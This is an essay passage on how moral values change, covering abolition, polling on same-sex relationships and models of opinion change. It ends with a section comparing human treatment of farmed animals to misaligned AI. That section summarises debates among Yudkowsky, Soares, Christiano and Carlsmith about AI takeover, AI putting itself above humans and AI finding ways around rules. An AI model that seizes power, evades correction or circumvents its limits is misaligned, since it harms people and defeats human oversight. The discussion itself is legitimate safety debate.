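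In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer argues that moral concern widens mainly through reasoning. He thinks that humans evolved to care about their relatives and about people who return favours. But someone who has to justify his conduct to a group can't just say that it benefits him, so he looks for reasons that others could accept. Those reasons also apply to people outside the group. If he follows them consistently, he will come to count the interests of foreigners, and eventually of animals. His ability to reason and his wish to justify himself stay constant, while the range of beings he cares about grows. Whether his aims change depends on whether he comes to care about strangers for their own sake or only about being consistent.

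Singer's theory predicts the direction of the change but doesn't easily explain its timing. People had known the Golden Rule for many centuries before 1787. Anderson (2015), studying the American abolitionists, concludes that arguments of this kind were largely ineffective against biases rooted in racism and inequality. *Is there progress in morality* finds it more plausible that concern widens through changes in feeling than through reasoning. Singer could answer that arguments work slowly, and that by the 1780s they had at least left slavery with few principled defenders.

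Philip Kitcher is a pragmatist, which means roughly that he judges ideas by how well they work in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, he thinks moral rules began as a remedy for "altruism failures", in which members of a group ignore each other's wishes. Early humans lived in small groups that could not survive without cooperation, so they benefited from rules that made people consider others even when they didn't feel like it. Morality improves when people find better solutions to such problems, much as a town can improve its roads by mending the worst potholes without planning a perfect network. The repairs serve the same function throughout, even though the townspeople aren't working towards a final goal.

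This theory explains how conduct can change before feelings do. A sea captain who obeyed the 1807 ban left Africans free whether or not he cared about them. The theory explains less clearly why Britons would have seen slavery as a problem to solve. If altruism failures occur between members of the same group, somebody first had to count Africans in Jamaica as members. The planters had a different problem, a shortage of labour, and slavery solved it. We can't predict which solution people will adopt unless we know whose problems count.

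Elizabeth Anderson, also a pragmatist, argues that power distorts people's moral judgement and that social movements can correct it. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts one of her examples, John Newton, a deeply religious man who took part in the slave trade without moral scruples. He came to look back on it in horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade. Newton had captained slave ships, so he can't have lacked information about them. Perhaps his livelihood had biased his judgement, just as expecting to eat meat seems to lower people's opinion of animals' minds. In that case his moral outlook may have been sound all along, and the bias affected only how he applied it. Or he may have begun to care about people he had been indifferent to.

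Anderson's theory predicts that once the people at the bottom can take part in the argument, norms will move in their favour. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with free labour after emancipation, and how freed people's disputes over its terms shaped what others understood freedom to mean. Britain's 1807 ban on the slave trade fits the theory less well because, as Brown notes, the abolitionists hardly ever asked enslaved people what they wanted. Enslaved people had more influence later. After a revolt in Jamaica in 1831, planters' militias killed hundreds of black people and burned churches, which disgusted much of the British public. Apprentices' unwillingness to work under coercion also helped end apprenticeship.

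Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), start from a moral capacity that evolution left flexible. When people face hostile outsiders, disease or scarcity, they tend to limit their concern to their own group. When life is safer, they can extend it to others. In Broome's notation, safety belongs after the semicolon, among the causes of preference, because it affects how much people care about strangers but is not their aim in including them. The theory is therefore a changed-objective account with a rule for when the change can happen. Natural selection produced the rule, so it can take effect without anyone optimising anything.

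The theory also predicts that people will become less inclusive when they feel threatened, and the British timeline roughly fits. Abolition stalled while conservatives feared a revolution like the one in France, and succeeded after the naval victory at Trafalgar in 1805 made the empire more secure. But Kaufmann and Pape explain this mainly by the calculations of a small ruling class. It is also unclear how safe people must feel to become more inclusive, since many wealthy and secure Britons had lived off slavery for generations.

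No one in 1750 could have used any of these theories to predict when the slave trade would end. But evidence from other cases could count against each of them.

| Theory | What stays constant | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper grasp of old concepts | Concepts such as liberty | Reformers rely on concepts that earlier generations lacked |
| Widening by reasoning | The ability to reason and the wish to justify oneself | People who reason more about their conduct include no more strangers |
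| Solving problems | The function of moral rules | New rules that solve no problem of cooperation last as long as those that do |
| Correcting bias | A capacity for moral judgement that power distorts | Norms change no faster when the people at the bottom can be heard |
| Responding to safety | A flexible moral capacity | Safer societies are no more inclusive than threatened ones |

### Progress and fixed standards

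Nearly everyone now regards the end of slavery as progress. But if people's values changed along the way, it is unclear whose values we should judge it by. That the people who changed approve of the change proves as little here as it did in Marta's case. *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson, 2023) proposes judging how a change came about. If people changed their norms because they had reduced their biases or tried out new ways of living, we have some reason to think the new norms are better.

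Moody-Adams accepts that we need a standard but thinks it is always a particular one. Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), a philosophy blog, explains that on her view we can say a society has become freer according to some conception of freedom, but not that it has become better in general. Buchanan and Powell are wary of defining progress by a fixed list of principles, because people have often been wrong about morality and a list written today might make our own mistakes permanent.

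All these philosophers rely on some standard, even though they do without a fixed final goal. A walker in fog can tell that she is going uphill without knowing where the summit is, as long as "higher" means the same at each step. Anderson's method, for example, assumes that less biased judgements are more trustworthy. People can revise such standards when they find fault with them, but anyone who says that Britain was better in 1840 than in 1780 has to apply the same standard to both dates, even if neither generation would have chosen it.

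We can judge a change by a standard that nobody pursued as an aim. If we judge the Act of 1807 by how many people it saved from slavery, it achieved much less than its supporters had hoped, because ships still carried an average of 525,000 enslaved people across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850. That standard applies whether the people who brought about the Act wanted to free slaves, avert God's anger, stay in office or become famous. So judging the change by a fixed standard gives us no reason to think anyone's objective was fixed. A constant aim also doesn't guarantee progress, since merchants' steady pursuit of profit had helped to bring the slave trade to its peak in the 1780s.

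## Attitudes to same-sex relationships

Nobody polled the British public about the slave trade, so historians have to infer changes in opinion from petitions and parliamentary votes. For same-sex relationships, pollsters have repeated the same questions for decades. The American figures below come from Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) and, for 2025, from Christianity Daily's *GOP Support for Same-Sex Marriage Drops for Third Year in a Row* (2025).

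| Year | Same-sex marriage should be legal | Gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% | Not asked |
| 2001 | – | 40% |
| 2022 | 71% | 71% |
| 2023 | 71% | 64% |
| 2025 | 68% | 64% |
| 2026 | 65% | 62% |

According to Rosenfeld in *Moving a Mountain*, no other attitude that American pollsters have measured has changed as much in so short a time as attitudes to same-sex relationships. In the British Social Attitudes survey, the share of people who said same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" fell from 17% in 1983 to 11% in 1987, during the AIDS epidemic, but had reached 67% by 2022.

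Most of the recent American decline is among Republicans, whose support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while Democrats stayed at 87%. Independents fell from 76% to 67% in the last year, though subgroup figures from polls of about 1,000 people are unreliable. Christianity Daily's *Support for Same-Sex Marriage Falls to 54%* reports a July 2026 Economist/YouGov poll that found 54% in favour, but 13% of its respondents were unsure. Among those who gave an opinion, 63% were in favour, not far below Gallup's 67%.

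### Changed minds and cohort replacement

Part of the long rise in approval may have happened without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 20% of an older generation and 70% of a younger one approve of same-sex relationships, and that everyone keeps the same view for life. If the two generations are equally large, 45% of the population approves. As older people die and more young people grow up with the same 70% approval rate, the older generation might shrink to 20% of the population. Approval would then be 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 60%.

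This process, cohort replacement, can't explain the whole American trend. In 2025, 57% of Americans aged 55 and over considered same-sex relations morally acceptable. They were all at least 31 in 2001, when 40% of all adults thought so. Deaths among the oldest, who were presumably the least accepting, may account for part of the 17-point difference, but probably not all of it.

The sociologist Dawn Baunach used American surveys from 1988 to 2010 to separate changes of mind from cohort replacement. She compared people born in the same years across successive surveys. If their average opinion moved, some of them must have changed their minds, whereas cohort replacement would appear as a difference between people born earlier and later. She attributed most of the growth in support for same-sex marriage to changed minds. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* likewise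 concludes that American opinion on moral issues has moved too fast for generational differences to explain.

*Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (2021) uses a survey that followed the same people from 2008 to 2016. It considers three reasons they might have changed their minds: more of them knew someone gay, fewer were religious, and more were educated. Rosenfeld finds that knowing gay people influenced attitudes in the 1980s and 1990s, when many Americans first learned that a friend or relative was gay.

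These explanations don't settle whether people's aims changed. A man who thought that gay people led miserable lives may learn from his cousin that he was wrong, or he may start to care about people whose happiness had never mattered to him. Loss of religion is sometimes easier to classify. If a woman opposed same-sex marriage only because she believed that God forbids it, her opposition was a derived preference, and it should disappear with the belief.

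### How rarely adults change their views

On most subjects, few adults seem to change their minds for good. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, analysed 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times over four years. They compared two models:

Active updating: answer now = last answer + new influences

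Settled dispositions: answer now = fixed personal baseline + temporary influences

If people update their views, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does, because it reflects any change of mind since the first. If their views are settled, the first two answers should predict the third equally well, since both are noisy measurements of the same baseline.

For example, 2,259 people said in all three interviews whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of them changed their answer. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257 should have changed back by the third interview, leaving 129 with the new answer. In fact, 147 kept it. Kiley and Vaisey infer that only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, had changed their minds for good. This may be too low. If people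 whose change was temporary go back half the time, the 110 who went back were half of 220 temporary changes, which leaves 37 lasting ones, or 1.6% of the sample. Lasting change was rare on either estimate. Kiley and Vaisey put it below 1% for most questions and never above 5%, and they found no evidence of it for 75 questions.

Gay rights were an exception. Answers to all six questions on the subject showed evidence of lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey had expected this, because Barack Obama, other leading Democrats and some Republicans came out in favour of same-sex marriage during those years. Americans also became more willing to legalise marijuana, but mainly because younger cohorts replaced older ones.

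If everyone had become slightly more accepting at the same rate, their method would not have registered the change as updating, so it may understate how many people changed. Four years is also a short time. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six surveys that followed people for much longer, and allows for lasting change after major life transitions.

When opinion shifts only because younger cohorts replace older ones, no adult has changed their mind, so neither the fixed-objective nor the changed-objective account describes a change in any adult. We then have to explain why young people formed different views from their parents. For same-sex relationships, we also have to explain why so many adults changed their minds.

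### Harm, fairness and the spread of opinions

Moral argument theory, which Pontus Strimling and Kimmo Eriksson developed, tries to predict which way opinion will move from the arguments available to each side. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, start from questionnaires about what people consider relevant to right and wrong. Arguments from harm, fairness and liberty carry weight with nearly everyone. Arguments from loyalty, authority and purity carry weight with moral conservatives but not with moral liberals. (In reality there is a continuum between the two groups.)

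People also agree surprisingly well on which arguments support which side. They associate support for same-sex marriage with fairness and liberty, and opposition with purity and authority. In the theory's terms, support therefore has an argument advantage, because its arguments can persuade both liberals and conservatives.

To see how this moves opinion, suppose that half of 1,000 liberals and half of 1,000 conservatives approve of same-sex marriage. Everyone talks to one randomly chosen person, and a tenth of those who hear a relevant argument for the opposite view switch to it. Of the 500 liberals who disapprove, 250 talk to someone who approves, and 25 of them switch. Of the 500 liberals who approve, 250 talk to someone who disapproves. If the argument advantage is 0.6, they are 60% less likely to switch than the liberals who disapprove, so only 10 do, and approval gains 15 liberals. Among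 conservatives, 25 switch in each direction. In the next round, 1,015 of the 2,000 people approve, so conservatives hear slightly more arguments for approval than against it, and more of them begin to approve too.

Strimling and colleagues give separate equations for liberals and conservatives. Adding them together, weighted by the size of each group, gives a simple result:

Change in overall support = d · s · a · q · l · (1 − m)

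Here d is the chance that a person hears an argument for someone else's opinion, s is the chance that a relevant opposing argument changes her mind, and a is the size of the argument advantage. The share of liberals in the population is q, the share of liberals who hold the better-supported opinion is l, and the share of the whole population who do is m. In the example, 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0075, which is 15 people out of 2,000. All the growth comes from liberals who already approve and are not persuaded by the arguments against. None of the terms can be negative, so in this model the share of people who hold the better-supported opinion never falls.

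### How well the theory predicts

Strimling and colleagues measured argument advantages by asking 965 people in the United States and Greece how well various arguments applied to each side of 33 moral issues. Ratings from the two countries were almost identical. The team compared these ratings with changes in opinion across 94 societies, using international surveys that began in the 1980s. Some of the results are below, with argument advantages on a scale from −1 to 1.

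| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change in the odds of agreeing, per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | × 1.9 |
| Immigrants should have the same rights | 0.47 | × 0.8 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | × 1.4 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | × 1.7 |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.20 | × 1.3 |
| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | × 0.8 |
| Parents beating children can be justified | −0.28 | × 1.2 |

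Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest advantage and grew fastest. If the odds of support were multiplied by 1.9 over ten years, support would rise from 27% to 41%. The odds of Americans supporting same-sex marriage grew slightly faster, roughly doubling every decade from 1996 to 2022. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling says change is slower on issues where both sides have strong arguments, such as euthanasia and pornography.

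Across all 33 issues, the correlation between argument advantage and change was 0.63, so the advantage accounts for about 40% of the variation in change. The theory did best where one side had a large advantage. By my count, opinion moved in the predicted direction on 13 of the 16 issues with an advantage of at least 0.3 either way, but on only 6 of the other 17.

Eleven of those 13 concern sex, marriage or family roles, so the theory's success is hard to distinguish from a single broad relaxation of sexual morality. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies, offers some evidence that moral change involves more than this. Norms had loosened overall in the previous twenty years, but they had tightened for the most inconsiderate behaviour, as expected if harm matters. They had also tightened for the most vulgar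 behaviour, which fits the theory less well.

It is also unclear whether arguments from harm and fairness are persuading more people or arguments from authority and purity are persuading fewer. These two kinds of argument usually support opposite sides, and opinion change towards a position correlates about as strongly with its having fewer arguments from loyalty, authority and purity (0.65) as with its having more from harm, fairness and liberty. The data might look much the same if people across the world became less religious or less deferential.

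Forecasts are a stricter test than past trends. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) published predictions for 102 American opinions before the next General Social Survey came out. The survey covered 60 of them, and the predicted direction was right for 68%, compared with 60% for a method that extended past trends. The figure rises to 76% without 14 questions connected to the protests over George Floyd's murder and the attack on the US Capitol, but the team chose to exclude these only after the survey. Forecasts about homosexuality were typically off by about 2 percentage points, compared with about 4 if no change had been assumed. The pandemic had forced the survey online and cut its response rate from 60% to 17%, so some apparent changes in opinion may not have been real.

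The theory has done reasonably well outside the United States. *Opinion Trends on Moral Issues* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) tested it on 98 issues in the United States and Britain, where opinion has moved in very similar ways. Souza (2020) applied it to Brazilian polls. In the global study, opinion moved faster in societies where people rely more on harm and fairness than on authority, loyalty and purity, as the theory predicts.

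### What stays fixed, and what the theory leaves out

Changes in attitudes to same-sex relationships are among the best evidence for a fixed element in moral change, because researchers can measure the arguments on each side and predict the direction of change with moderate success.

The evidence for past decades is weaker than the evidence from forecasts, because the team measured the arguments after most of the change had happened. People may associate homosexuality with fairness today partly because campaigners spent decades presenting it as a matter of fairness. In 1985, opponents might have relied more on claims about harm, such as the spread of disease. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages are stable over time.

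Even if the theory is right, its fixed element is which arguments persuade people, and this need not be an aim. A liberal who always wanted to treat people fairly and comes to see that fairness requires same-sex marriage fits the fixed-objective account. The conservatives in the model don't fit it. They find both sides equally persuasive and drift towards approval because they hear more people argue for it. The model also doesn't distinguish a person who applies an old concern for fairness to a new case from one who starts to give fairness more weight.

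People may also pick arguments to suit opinions they already hold. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* describes studies of attitudes to sex work in which both supporters and opponents of decriminalisation often appealed to harm. But how much people cared about harm in general did not predict their position.

The theory assumes, without explaining why, that arguments about harm and fairness persuade almost everyone. It also doesn't explain why opinion on homosexuality started to change when it did, since people could have made the fairness argument in 1950. Strimling told Nautilus, in *Is the Psychology of Greta Thunberg's Climate Activism Effective?*, that the process works only if people discuss the issue. In the equation, d must have been close to zero while hardly anyone talked openly about homosexuality. It may have risen as more gay people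 came out to their friends and families, but the model doesn't include that cause.

The recent American decline is harder to fit to the model, which doesn't allow overall support to fall. Cohort replacement can't explain it either. In 2025, 79% of Americans aged 18 to 34 supported same-sex marriage, so new adults should have been raising the average. Kiley and Vaisey found that people do make lasting changes of party, so some Republicans who favour same-sex marriage may have left the party. That would lower the Republican figure without anyone changing their mind about marriage, but it couldn't lower the national figure, so some people must have turned against same-sex marriage.

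Strimling and colleagues expect events, court rulings and politicians' statements to disturb opinion for a time, after which the steady pressure of arguments should prevail. Recent political opposition includes measures calling for a ban on same-sex marriage, which lawmakers have introduced in at least 11 states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* (2026). But opinion has also become stricter on subjects with little connection to gay rights. Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues* reports that between 2022 and 2026, the share of Americans who consider gambling morally acceptable fell from 70% to 57%, and the share who accept having a baby outside marriage fell from 70% to 58%.

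Opponents of same-sex marriage may also have found better arguments. Tony Perkins, who leads the conservative Family Research Council, attributes the decline in support partly to commercial surrogacy, which he says deprives children of a mother or a father. Arguments like this, based on harm and children's rights, can persuade liberals too. If they spread, supporters' advantage would shrink or even reverse, and the theory could explain the decline only by dropping its assumption that the arguments stay the same. If support keeps falling for another decade while the arguments don't change, the theory is probably wrong about this issue.

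### Whether a culture has an objective

A culture has no single chooser, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for its objective to stay the same or change. One option is to look only at its members' aims. In the example where approval rose from 45% to 60%, every member's aims stayed fixed for life and nobody changed their mind. An onlooker who treated that society as one person would still conclude that it had changed its mind.

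Another option is to look for a constant rule by which values pass from person to person. The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier model parents who judge their children's lives by their own values, and so want their children to share them. Parents can put effort into passing on their values. If they fail, the child copies a randomly chosen member of society. Suppose that 20% of parents disapprove of same-sex relationships and succeed in passing this on half the time, while the other 80% succeed only 10% of the time. Among children of disapproving parents, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% disapprove. Among the other children, 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% do. In the next generation, disapproval therefore rises to

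0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 18% = 26.4%

In Bisin and Verdier's model, parents in a minority have more reason to work at passing on their values, because their children are unlikely to pick them up from anyone else. As the minority grows, its parents need to try less, and the population tends towards a mixture in which both groups try equally hard. Moral argument theory, by contrast, predicts that one side eventually wins everyone over. Bisin and Verdier's model could help explain why a shrinking group of opponents holds out, but it describes change over generations, so it can't explain a fall in support within four years.

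Each parent in this model cares only about her own children, so none aims at the final mixture. Similarly, in Mackie's account, no family aimed to keep foot-binding going. A stable outcome or a steady trend is therefore not evidence that anyone wanted it.

In Strimling and Eriksson's model, overall support for the better-supported opinion never falls, so one could still call that support the culture's objective. This description predicts something, unlike the function that gave Marta's actual life a score of 1 and every other life 0, but it describes a trend that can occur without anyone pursuing it. If a government banned all discussion of same-sex relationships, d would drop to zero and support would stop rising. Campaigners would look for a way round the ban because they want people to be accepted, but nothing in the rule of transmission would make the culture as a whole look for one.

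## Human treatment of farmed animals as a picture of misaligned AI

A misaligned AI is one whose aims differ in important ways from those its makers intended. Some people who worry about such AI compare it to humans who farm animals. Humans are cleverer and more powerful than pigs, and they confine and kill pigs for food, so an AI that is cleverer and more powerful than humans might do something similar to us. Other people find hope in the same comparison, because some humans give up meat for the animals' sake.

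### How many animals, and how many vegans

People killed 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, or about 11 for every human alive, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data. That was 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Most were chickens. Ducks came second with 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined. The figures leave out animals that die of disease or accidents before slaughter, according to Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare*.

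Governments record fish by weight, so researchers have to estimate how many there are. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) uses the tonnage from fish farms and the typical weight of each species at slaughter. It estimates that the number of farmed fish killed grew ninefold from 1990 to 2019, when it reached about 124 billion. Fishcount, the project Alison Mood works for, has since published figures for 2022 that also cover crustaceans such as shrimps. *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024) makes a similar estimate for wild fish, some of which become animal feed or bait.

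| Animals | Period | Number killed or caught in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed land animals | 2024 | 88 billion |
| Farmed fish | 2022 | 133 billion (range 86 to 181 billion) |
| Farmed crustaceans | 2022 | 630 billion (range 310 to 950 billion) |
| Wild fish | Average for 2000–2019 | 1.1 to 2.2 trillion |

Vegans are rare, but their exact number is unknown. Faunalytics' *The Aspirational Plate* (2026) reviews 837 sources from 58 countries. On average, 1.65% of Europeans say they are vegan, but only 1.01% eat a vegan diet. The European share has risen by about 0.1 percentage points a year, and at that rate it would take 90 years to go from 1% to 10%. The review found no nationally representative figures for South Asia or Sub-Saharan Africa, where nearly 40% of the world's people live. The Vegetarian Resource Group's *How many adult vegans and vegetarians are in the U.S.?* (2026) reports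 that 3% of 2,096 US adults said in January 2026 that they never eat meat, fish, dairy or eggs. The poll has a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points, and some respondents may eat foods they say they never eat.

### Four arguments in one comparison

People use the comparison with animals to make at least four different arguments, which cast humans in different parts.

| Argument | Who stands for the AI | Who stands for humanity | Who stands for the trainer |
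|---|---|---|---|
| The powerful neglect the weak | Humans | Animals | Nobody |
| Training produces unintended aims | Humans | Nobody | Natural selection |
| The powerful may care a little | Humans who care about animals | Animals | Natural selection |
| AI learns from our example | The AI itself | Humans, treated as animals are now | Humans |

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument about power in the 2019 documentary *iHuman*. He said that people are fond of animals but don't ask their permission before building a road between two cities. By this argument, an AI could harm people without hating them if their interests got in its way. Participants in online discussions of AI add that rulers have often tolerated their subjects' freedom because they needed the subjects' work or feared a revolt. Animals can't bargain or rebel, and people treat them accordingly. A sufficiently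 powerful AI might need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from them.

The comparison fits badly in one respect. Animals did not create humans or choose what humans would care about, whereas developers build AI systems, train them to be helpful, test them, and decide which ones to release. The training may fail, but the history of farming can't show how likely that is.

Farmers also keep animals because the animals are useful. They breed billions of chickens a year because people buy them, and would breed hardly any if everyone were vegan. An AI with good enough machines would have no use for human labour, so it would have no reason to farm people. People would then be more like the animals in the path of Sutskever's road, or like working horses, which farmers stopped breeding in large numbers once they had tractors. Farming would be a better picture of a future in which somebody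 wanted human-like minds for some purpose and could make as many as they liked.

This also limits what a "vegan" AI would do for us. A vegan refuses to exploit pigs but doesn't necessarily want pigs to exist. One participant in these discussions loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well, but says a future without chickens wouldn't trouble him. An AI with the same attitude to humans would never mistreat them but might let them die out.

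The argument about training comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Natural selection "trained" humans in the sense that genes that made more copies of themselves became more common. Yet humans want sweet food and sex, and they use contraception. By analogy, developers could train an AI for one thing and get a system that pursues something else, and the difference would become obvious only once the system had new options.

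This argument doesn't involve farmed animals. It also has no counterpart to the humans a misaligned AI would harm, since natural selection had no wishes for people to frustrate. But sparing pigs does little or nothing to spread human genes, so a vegan's concern for them is, like contraception, an unintended result of natural selection. If training gives an AI aims that nobody planned, some of those aims could likewise be kind.

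Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who reviewed the book shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, points out a difference between natural selection and AI training. Natural selection couldn't have made people aim at spreading their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. AI systems learn from human writing, so they probably learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, while training is still shaping what they do. A system can understand honesty without being honest, but Carlsmith thinks having the concept makes the system more likely to develop motives based on it.

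Carlsmith also argues that fairly simple training has already produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. He says that people who treat an AI's bad behaviour as evidence that training is hard should treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easier than they feared. He still finds it plausible that AI systems' motives would look very strange to us if we understood them properly.

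The remaining pessimistic argument is that AI might learn from humans how to treat weaker beings. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, warn that humanity's moral record is so poor that giving AI human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. Their warning isn't only about animal farming, but farming is an obvious case to test because nearly everyone takes part in it.

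An AI could learn either of two rules from farming. "Humans matter more than other animals" and "cleverer beings matter more than less clever ones" both fit the way people treat pigs, because humans are the cleverest animals. An AI cleverer than people would protect them if it learned the first rule, but put itself above them if it learned the second. Most people would save a newborn baby before an adult pig, although the pig can solve more problems, which suggests they follow the first rule. However, their choice also fits a third rule, "my own kind matters more", and an AI might take its own kind to be other AIs.

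Human practice may not follow any single rule. In the experiments that Piazza describes, people cared about a tapir's intelligence but not a pig's. The texts that AI systems learn from include the case against eating meat, so an AI that learned only from us would still encounter both views. If developers could reliably choose an AI's values, their choice would matter more than how people in general treat animals. Some participants in the online discussions think that humanity has to become much kinder to the weak before anyone can trust it to choose those values. Others reply that virtue doesn't help if nobody knows how to put good values into a machine. These positions are compatible, since a good outcome might require both greater kindness and that technical knowledge.

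### The dispute over small amounts of kindness

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has used human concern for animals to argue against the claim that an AI in control would almost certainly kill everyone because it cared so little about them that it would rather use their atoms for something else. But in an online debate with Soares, he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and said that handing over control would probably be a mistake even if it didn't.

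He argues that humans care a little about what weaker creatures want. He thinks they would collectively spend far more than a millionth of their resources on whatever weak creatures existed, although cows would get only a small part of that. Humans kill cows because they value what they get from it, and wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small benefit. Someone who is confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on humans must think the AI is at least a million times less kind than humans, the only minds of this sort we have seen.

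Christiano also thinks that a mind with many different preferences is likely to have a kind one among them. He gives no formula, but a simple one captures the idea. If a mind has n preferences, and each has an independent chance q of being kind, then

P(at least one kind preference) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is one in a thousand, the probability is about 1% for a mind with 10 preferences, 63% for one with 1,000 and over 99% for one with 5,000. A preference that uses only a tiny share of a mind's resources would also put that mind at little disadvantage, so evolution and training would have little tendency to remove the preference.

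In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, published on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the assumptions that an AI's preferences would be independent of each other and that any benevolent preference would be enough. They argue that the preferences would distort each other. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children if they could. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve people might first alter them to suit its other preferences.

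Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI would have to care about people "in precisely the right way", because even giving free people what they want can mean many things. An AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous of them. These are only illustrations, and Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI more likely wouldn't care at all. Suppose that only one in a thousand kind preferences is of a sort that people would want. Then q falls to one in a million, and the probability for a mind with 5,000 preferences falls from over 99% to 0.5%. Nobody knows the true value of q, which helps explain why the two sides draw such different expectations from the same human example.

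Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about why humans are kind. Yudkowsky has listed about ten causes that he considers accidents of human history, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand other people. Christiano replies that a long list supports his own view. If a single odd accident had made humans kind, other minds would probably lack it, but if ten causes each contributed, other minds probably have a few causes of their own. AI systems, for example, learn from the writing of people who are at least somewhat kind, and they do better in training if they behave kindly.

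Christiano argues that any species that built a powerful AI would have to ask whether it would be kind, even if the species had no kindness itself. So humans did not pick the question because of the answer they already had. This is his reply to the objection that he expects AI to share a human trait just because humans have it, as a species that loved art might expect its machines to love art. He concedes that one difference counts against him. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were much less intelligent than we are, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness were a serious handicap in enough of that training, the AI would eventually lose it.

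Soares doubts that humans are kind in the sense Christiano's argument requires. He expects that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would try to teach it values such as friendship instead of giving it what it wanted. Christiano thinks most people would try helping in another way if they found that others hated their help. Farms offer little evidence on this point, because few people have seriously tried to find out what pigs want and pigs can't explain it, whereas humans could at least tell an AI that they objected.

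Other participants think Christiano overrates human kindness. A woman who earns $50,000 a year meets the threshold of a millionth by giving five cents to an animal charity. If she also spends $500 on meat, she spends 10,000 times as much on harming animals as on helping them. People's kindness also depends on whom they count as one of their own, and at times they have shown none to entire groups of human beings. An AI with a little of every human motive might also have some cruelty, and the formula above applies equally to cruel and kind preferences. Christiano had set spite aside because he was arguing only against the claim that AI would be indifferent.

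Much therefore depends on how expensive it would be to spare people. When Marta gave an animal's suffering a weight of only 1, she still ate meat, which was worth 4.2 to her against 3 for a plant meal. If she had liked lentils enough to value a plant meal at 4.5, the same small concern would have been enough to stop her. (Without any concern she would have chosen meat, at 5.)

An AI that controlled the resources of many stars would give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth to humans, so a very small amount of kindness might be enough. But at the beginning, when the Earth was nearly all the AI had, it would have to give up nearly everything. If several AIs were competing, those that left nothing for humans might also outgrow those that left something. The number of animals people kill shows how little weak concern achieves when acting on it means giving up something they enjoy every day.

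### Protection without affection

Carlsmith doubts that people's safety has to depend on an AI wanting the right future for them. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that an AI with slightly wrong aims could ruin the world if it pursued them with enormous power and accepted no correction. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of an AI that shares every human value except a liking for novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day forever. Carlsmith answers that developers should aim to build AI that follows instructions safely, which includes refusing to seize power.

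An AI of this kind needs motives that apply to its own actions, much as an honest person simply won't lie. These motives don't have to be exactly like a human's. Carlsmith compares them to programs that recognise images, which make some mistakes no human would make but are still reliable enough to use.

Similar rules already protect some animals. Most people leave a neighbour's sheep alone because they don't steal, whether or not they care about sheep. The rule against stealing can therefore protect the sheep from people who feel no affection for it, but it doesn't protect the sheep from its owner.

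A powerful agent may also find a way around a rule. If the law bans one type of cage, a farmer who wants cheap eggs may switch to a slightly different cage. Carlsmith takes the equivalent problem in AI seriously, and wants developers to limit what an AI can do as well as shape its motives. He argues that Yudkowsky and Soares treat a takeover as having almost no downside for the AI, so that any ambition would be enough to make it try. If an attempt could fail, or required acts that the AI was strongly averse to, a little ambition might not be enough. Even so, he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain AI systems smarter than humans.

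### What each account of moral change implies

So far, the comparison has treated human concern for animals as fixed. But Marta used to eat pork and now refuses it, and one might hope that a misaligned AI would change similarly if it thought for long enough. Whether that hope is reasonable depends partly on what kind of change Marta went through.

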